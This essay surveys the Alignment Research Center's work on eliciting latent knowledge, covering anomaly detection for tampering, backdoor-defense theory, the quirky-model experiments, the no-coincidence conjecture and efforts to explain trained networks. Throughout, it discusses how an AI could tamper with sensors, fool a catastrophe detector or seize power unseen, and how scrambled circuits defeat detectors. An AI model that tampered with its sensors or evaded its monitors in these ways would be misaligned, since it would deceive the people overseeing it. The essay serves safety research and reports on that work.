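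His closest candidate comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a random number a and computing whether aⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by n. Every prime passes, but so do rare composites called Carmichael numbers. For example, 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a prime factor of 561. Somebody who knew only the Fermat test might use it to search for a prime with some other property. If that property was rare among primes and common among composites, the search could return a Carmichael number. In the analogy, primes correspond to happy people on camera, Carmichael numbers to tampering, and the search to an AI looking for a plan that looks good.

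Better tests do separate primes from Carmichael numbers, so this is not a true counterexample. One of them looks for extra square roots of 1, which only composites have. But mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they found such tests in the 1970s, and Christiano knew of no automatic way to get from the Fermat test to the better ones. ARC would need a method that does this for whatever a network has learned.

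In the discussion of the Alignment Research Center's post, Christiano listed other cases, each with an efficient test. For example, the determinant of a sparse matrix (a number computed by adding and subtracting products of its entries) can be zero because every product includes a zero entry, or because nonzero products happen to cancel. To tell which, one can replace the nonzero entries with random numbers and recompute the determinant, since a chance cancellation is very unlikely to recur.

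Despite these examples, Christiano gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim was both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. He thought that if the claim failed, most other approaches to alignment would be damaged too. If no efficient test for tampering exists, training cannot produce a reporter that applies one, however well it rewards honesty.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of the question as a game. An attacker receives a randomly chosen input, the trigger, and alters a function's output there while changing almost nothing else. A defender who can inspect the function must tell the trigger from an ordinary input. The paper proves that a defender with unlimited computing power can do this reliably if the altered share of inputs is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension,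 a measure of how varied the possible functions are. A defender with realistic computing power can still succeed for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, this defender cannot succeed for circuits in general, because the attacker can scramble the circuit.

The last result rules out a detector that works on arbitrary circuits but leaves open one that works on trained networks. Christiano argued in 2022 that if training can find a scrambled circuit, it should also be able to find how to unscramble that circuit. The detector would then need information from training as well as the finished network.

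### Experiments with quirky models

Mallen and Belrose (2023) also tried the task on language models. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, they trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in a question and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. When "Bob" appears, for instance, a model accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. They made 96 of these "quirky" models from eight models and 12 sets of questions.

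Mallen and Belrose built the detector using only Alice's easiest questions. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the answer from each layer's activations, the numbers the network computes along the way. They recorded the usual pattern of the probes' outputs and scored each new question by how far its probe outputs were from that pattern. They then tested whether the scores could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen Bob question scores higher than a randomly chosen Alice question, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best type of probe averaged 0.94, with near-perfect results on arithmetic and 0.78 on science questions.

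EleutherAI, which ran the study, later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score just by noticing which name was in the question. Its researchers replaced the two names with a set of Alice-like names and a set of Bob-like names, and tested the detector on names it had not seen. Scores fell on several sets of questions.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used this harder version with two models, Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. They tried many detectors. Some had to catch an anomaly the first time it appeared, while others could study the unlabeled test questions beforehand. The best detector of the first kind had an average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama, and the best of the second kind averaged 0.94 and 0.79. Scores varied widely between tasks.

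| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

No detector worked on every task and model. Some of the failures happened because Llama never learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on some tasks. But it did learn to do so for city populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did poorly. The city populations task was also unintentionally unfair, because the correct answers shifted from all "yes" in Alice's easy questions to all "no" in her hard ones, although detectors still worked on this task with Mistral.

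When Alice and Bob would give the same answer, only the reason for the answer differs, as in the vault when real and faked footage look alike. The best detector for Mistral still scored 0.93 on these questions. But it may have been responding to the kind of name in the question, and real tampering may not come with such a clear signal.

None of these detectors used a heuristic explanation, so the experiments did not test ARC's own method. Most detectors measured how far a network's activations were from their usual pattern, and different ways of measuring this tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Johnston and colleagues also tried estimating how much each part of the network affected the answer, which is somewhat closer to looking for a cause. This did worse overall, but where activations gave no signal, it sometimes did better than guessing. The results show how hard the task is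 for simple methods.

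## Finding explanations for trained networks

Every version of the check requires an explanation that ARC does not yet have. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), Christiano called finding one the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk. He had some intuition for why ARC could define explanations and use them to test new outputs, but no simple account of why anyone could find them. He still expected ARC to spend closer to 30% than 70% of its effort on the search, because he thought the question would be easier to study once ARC had a better definition of an explanation.

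### Growing the explanation alongside the model

Suppose that one neuron in a predictor represents a person standing in front of the camera. Christiano thought that finding this neuron would be the hard part of explaining why the predicted footage shows a face, and that the neuron would also distinguish real people from tampering. He did not expect real networks to be this simple, but he thought the same held for more complicated representations. ARC's plan therefore requires much of the same progress as mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks. It is less demanding in one respect, because no person has to understand the explanation.

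An explanation can be enormous. The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. If an explanation of some behavior needs no more than that, a program could search for it during training. If training finds the model by random search, finding the explanation would take no longer. If training instead improves the model by small changes, each should require no larger a change to the explanation. Christiano thought this could plausibly extend to gradient descent.

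He also gave a counterexample to the assumption about size. The rules of the Game of Life take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but the reason for a correlation might be a pattern of 250 cells. But such a pattern can cause a large correlation only if it often appears in randomly filled grids, so a program that searches random grids for as long as the model simulates them should find it. Christiano conjectured that finding an explanation never takes more computation than finding and running the model. His main evidence was that nobody had yet produced a clear counterexample.

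### Whether failure would defeat every approach

Christiano thought that failure here might be a problem for ELK in general, because training cannot produce an honest reporter if no efficient test can discriminate between safety and tampering. This reasoning holds if discrimination is impossible. Finding explanations specific enough to separate the two kinds of plan would then be impossible too, because they would provide a way to discriminate. But discrimination might be possible even if nobody can find such explanations, since training might produce a reliable tampering detector that nobody could derive from an explanation, just as it produces image classifiers that nobody can explain. Some other way of rewarding honest reporters could then still work. Christiano's only reason for connecting the two problems was a hunch that an argument for discrimination would probably suggest one for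 explanation.

Even if it were impossible to distinguish different mechanisms, some options would remain. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* suggests making sensors harder to corrupt than the intended task is to perform. Another option is to build sensors that an AI could corrupt only deliberately, and then detect attempts to do so. Neither is attractive. If a "sensor reading" is whatever ends up in a data center, an AI that seized the data center could rewrite it. But a failed search for explanations would not by itself show that ELK has no solution.

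### The no-coincidence principle

ARC bases its belief that explanations exist on a principle proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that if an outrageous coincidence seems to happen in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. ARC considers a trained network's success similarly surprising, since a random network does far worse.

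The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate can be run backwards. Take a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and if the circuit acted like a random shuffle, each would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving such an output. The chance that none does is about

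(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

When n is 10, about a thousand of the roughly one million inputs should give such an output, and the chance that none do is e⁻¹⁰²⁴. Yet if a circuit flips every bit, none of these inputs give such an output, for an obvious reason.

ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking program that reads a circuit together with reasonably short advice. Every circuit with the property has some advice that makes the program accept it, while 99% of random circuits have none. Changing 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists have long doubted. ARC's version requires less than a proof, because the program may wrongly accept a few circuits.

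Hilton explained in a comment that the principle does not cover coincidences expected by chance. Ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten should be true for no reason. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

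Matolcsi considered the general principle dubious. His most worrying example was the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it. ARC was therefore committed to the view that the conjecture was either false or had a simple explanation that everyone had missed.

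ARC has said that if its conjecture turned out to be false, it might lose faith that networks are explainable and change direction. Even if the conjecture is true, it only guarantees that good advice exists, and ARC would still have to find that advice.

### Facts with no reason inside the network

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (May 2025), Hilton recommended Matolcsi's critique to readers who wanted to understand the objections to ARC's plan. Matolcsi's greatest fear about finding explanations was empirical regularities, patterns in the data that may have no further explanation.

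GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason includes the 2008 election and the history behind it, which are not inside the network, so an explanation of GPT-2 has to take the pairing as a given fact about the training data. But if an explanation can also take "the model behaves well when asked to" as a given fact about the data, it is no help against a deceptive model. Matolcsi did not know how to decide which facts an explanation can take as given.

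ARC planned at the time to score explanations by how well they covered what mattered, and to let a search with a limited computing budget find the easiest and most important parts first. Matolcsi thought the score might reward the wrong discoveries. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but have no theory connecting the two. The search might then spend its budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never find any deception by the model. Restricting the search to what the model itself knows would prevent this, but Matolcsi could not see how to define that restriction.

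A model's success may also depend on things outside it, such as a Python interpreter or the people it talks to. Explaining such success often requires appealing to somebody's goals and competence. For example, shoppers expect full shelves because it is the staff's job to fill them. But these teleological explanations fit faked footage as well as genuine footage. Matolcsi put the chance that ARC's ambitious plan would work at about 0%. He understood that his former colleagues usually put it at 10–20%.

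Hilton replied in the comments that empirical regularities were among the biggest objections, but wanted first to develop a framework for explaining networks, which would probably be useful for something. Matolcsi asked for a valuable application that would avoid this objection. After discussing this with others, Hilton conceded that no realistic application to alignment could avoid it, because any model that posed a serious problem would have learned from real data.

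In 2026, after returning to ARC, Christiano gave a bolder answer in the same comments. ARC had once been prepared to treat some facts of pure computation as inexplicable, such as the fact that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. This was alarming, because ARC might then have had to treat a model's honesty as inexplicable too. ARC now thinks it must explain everything that follows from computation alone. It may take facts as given only when they describe the inputs, and even then it should prefer simple ones. For example, "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

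In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives a reason for treating data differently from a model's parameters. Training has shaped the parameters to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, but nothing has shaped the natural world that way.

This answer is much clearer than the one Matolcsi had received earlier. It also makes ARC's task harder, as Christiano acknowledged, because ARC can no longer dismiss a difficult computation as an empirical regularity. ARC must still decide which facts about the data to model, and Winer writes that it has spent very little time on this concretely. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with the details.

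### Competing with random sampling

For now, ARC is working with mathematically defined inputs instead of real data. *Competing with sampling* describes the measurable goal that ARC adopted for this work in 2025. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. ARC conjectures that analyzing the network can always give an estimate at least as accurate with the same amount of computation, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

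The estimate must be "mechanistic", which ARC cannot yet define formally. Roughly, the estimator may not extrapolate from the inputs it has checked to those it hasn't. Suppose its initial estimate of the average is 0, and it then checks 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator may count only those 100 inputs, so its estimate stays close to 0 until an explanation supports predicting 1 for the rest.

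ARC defends the principle by arguing that any discrepancy sampling can detect must have a source. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs when a simple estimate predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the difference arises because some gates share inputs, an explanation can specify those gates. If instead only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations, an explanation can specify the ten bits and the estimator can check the combinations.

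An explanation could cheat by simply stating the answer, so ARC requires it to help with many randomly chosen questions. Let M(c, x) be the network's output for question c and random input x, and let G(c) be the estimate for question c. With as much computing time as 1/ε² runs of the network, G must satisfy

E_c[(G(c) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].

The left side is the estimator's average squared error, and the right side is the error that sampling would achieve. The explanation may be about as long as the list of the network's parameters. A further version, "train and explain", requires a program to find the explanation while observing training, in roughly the time training takes. This makes Christiano's 2022 conjecture much more precise.

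### Success on random networks

ARC's strongest result so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function, such as changing negative numbers to zero. The paper's method takes an MLP with random weights and estimates its average output over normally distributed inputs without running the network.

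Wu and colleagues used cumulant propagation, carrying forward cumulants up to some chosen order K. The effect of multiplying by the weights is easy to calculate exactly. They approximated the function between layers with a series of polynomials and dropped the later terms. In a network of width n, two different neurons typically have a covariance of about 1/√n, so the dropped terms become small as the network gets wider. But a neuron's covariance with itself does not shrink, so they had to separately handle terms that repeat a neuron. With this and one other correction, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ instead of ceasing to improve with width.

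Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently strict accuracy target, their method needs about n times less computation than sampling. The proof covers only networks with polynomial functions between layers. In experiments with more common functions and a width of 256, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10–100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. It was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events, which is the other main use ARC sees for explanations.

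These results show that another method can beat sampling in a case where many people would think only to sample. But they do not test the search for explanations, because a random network has no learned structure to explain. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

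By November 2025, ARC had made some progress on that step for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. After training, the low-order cumulants may no longer be the largest, so dropping the higher-order ones is unsafe. ARC's explanation instead consists of the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network, and ARC believes a program could learn them during training. It had not yet found an efficient way to turn them into an estimate in every case.

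### Failure on a network with 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of tiny trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has worked longest on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. It considers such a network fully understood when the total surprise, in bits, is no greater than the amount of selection that went into training.

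| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | ARC's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Complete |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

For the 10-parameter network, ARC divided the possible inputs into regions and checked how the network behaved in each. The explanation has about 40 bits of surprise and predicts the error rate of roughly 1 in 13,000. The number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length, so this approach would not work for the 432-parameter network. For that network, ARC worked out what 5 of the 16 hidden neurons do. Some track the largest number so far, and others track the largest when one recent number is left out. This helps find the second-largest number, which is the largest once the overall largest is left out.

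ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC could not match them to parts of its own design. It also could not keep track of the errors in its approximations. It therefore has no good estimate of the trained network's accuracy, and has challenged others to produce one that competes with sampling.

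In August 2026 Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet succeed "even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He presumably had in mind a method that scales, since ARC had already explained the smallest ones by hand. I think this failure outweighs the encouraging result on random networks, because the AlgZoo models are trained and have only a few hundred parameters.

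Other teams have moved away from trying to explain networks fully. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could address more directly. Anthropic's team made a similar change, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026).

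### Watching training

Scrambling could hide a finished network's structure from any efficient observer, so ARC does not expect to succeed by studying only the finished network. Winer writes that, to avoid this problem, ARC plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. The estimator would then receive these records as advice.

Winer's example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, can reproduce the whole network. But running it means repeating the training, so useful advice might also include longer programs that run faster. Winer calls many of these ideas half-baked because ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. He writes that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC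 had posted no newer research on its blog by mid-November 2026.

Matolcsi also pointed out a practical difficulty. A company might keep building on a base model it had trained years earlier, in which case ARC would have missed the training it needed to watch and might have to ask the company to start again.

### What happened to ELK

The new goal leaves the hardest part of ELK for later. *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical "catastrophe detector", such as a group of AI models that carefully investigates another model's outputs. Developers would train that model to reduce the estimated probability that the detector raises an alarm. ARC's recent work addresses how to estimate this probability when catastrophes are rare, but not the possibility that a capable model could fool the detector, just as the SmartVault could fool its cameras.

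Mechanistic anomaly detection was supposed to solve that problem. Winer now lists it as optional and "mostly on the back burner", and writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Some of Winer's colleagues remain optimistic, but Winer does not think anyone at ARC can spell out how it would work.

*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes the plan as two bets. Christiano, who became ARC's executive director in August 2026, thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding them for neural networks is tractable. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

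In the comments, Christiano explained what success might look like for a chess-playing AI. The estimated chance of winning would fall when the AI stopped trying to win, even though the explanation would never state that it had stopped. Similarly, ARC could estimate the chance that an investigation of some incident would find something horribly wrong. That estimate should rise sharply if the AI began to seize power.

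This would not work if the AI could seize power in a way that no investigation would reveal, which is the situation ELK was meant to address. ARC would then need to ask about the causes of people's observations, such as the diamond that makes the camera views agree, instead of the observations themselves. Christiano has some ideas for doing this, but says they are "far from a complete story". He has not spent much time on them recently because he expects finding explanations to be the main bottleneck.
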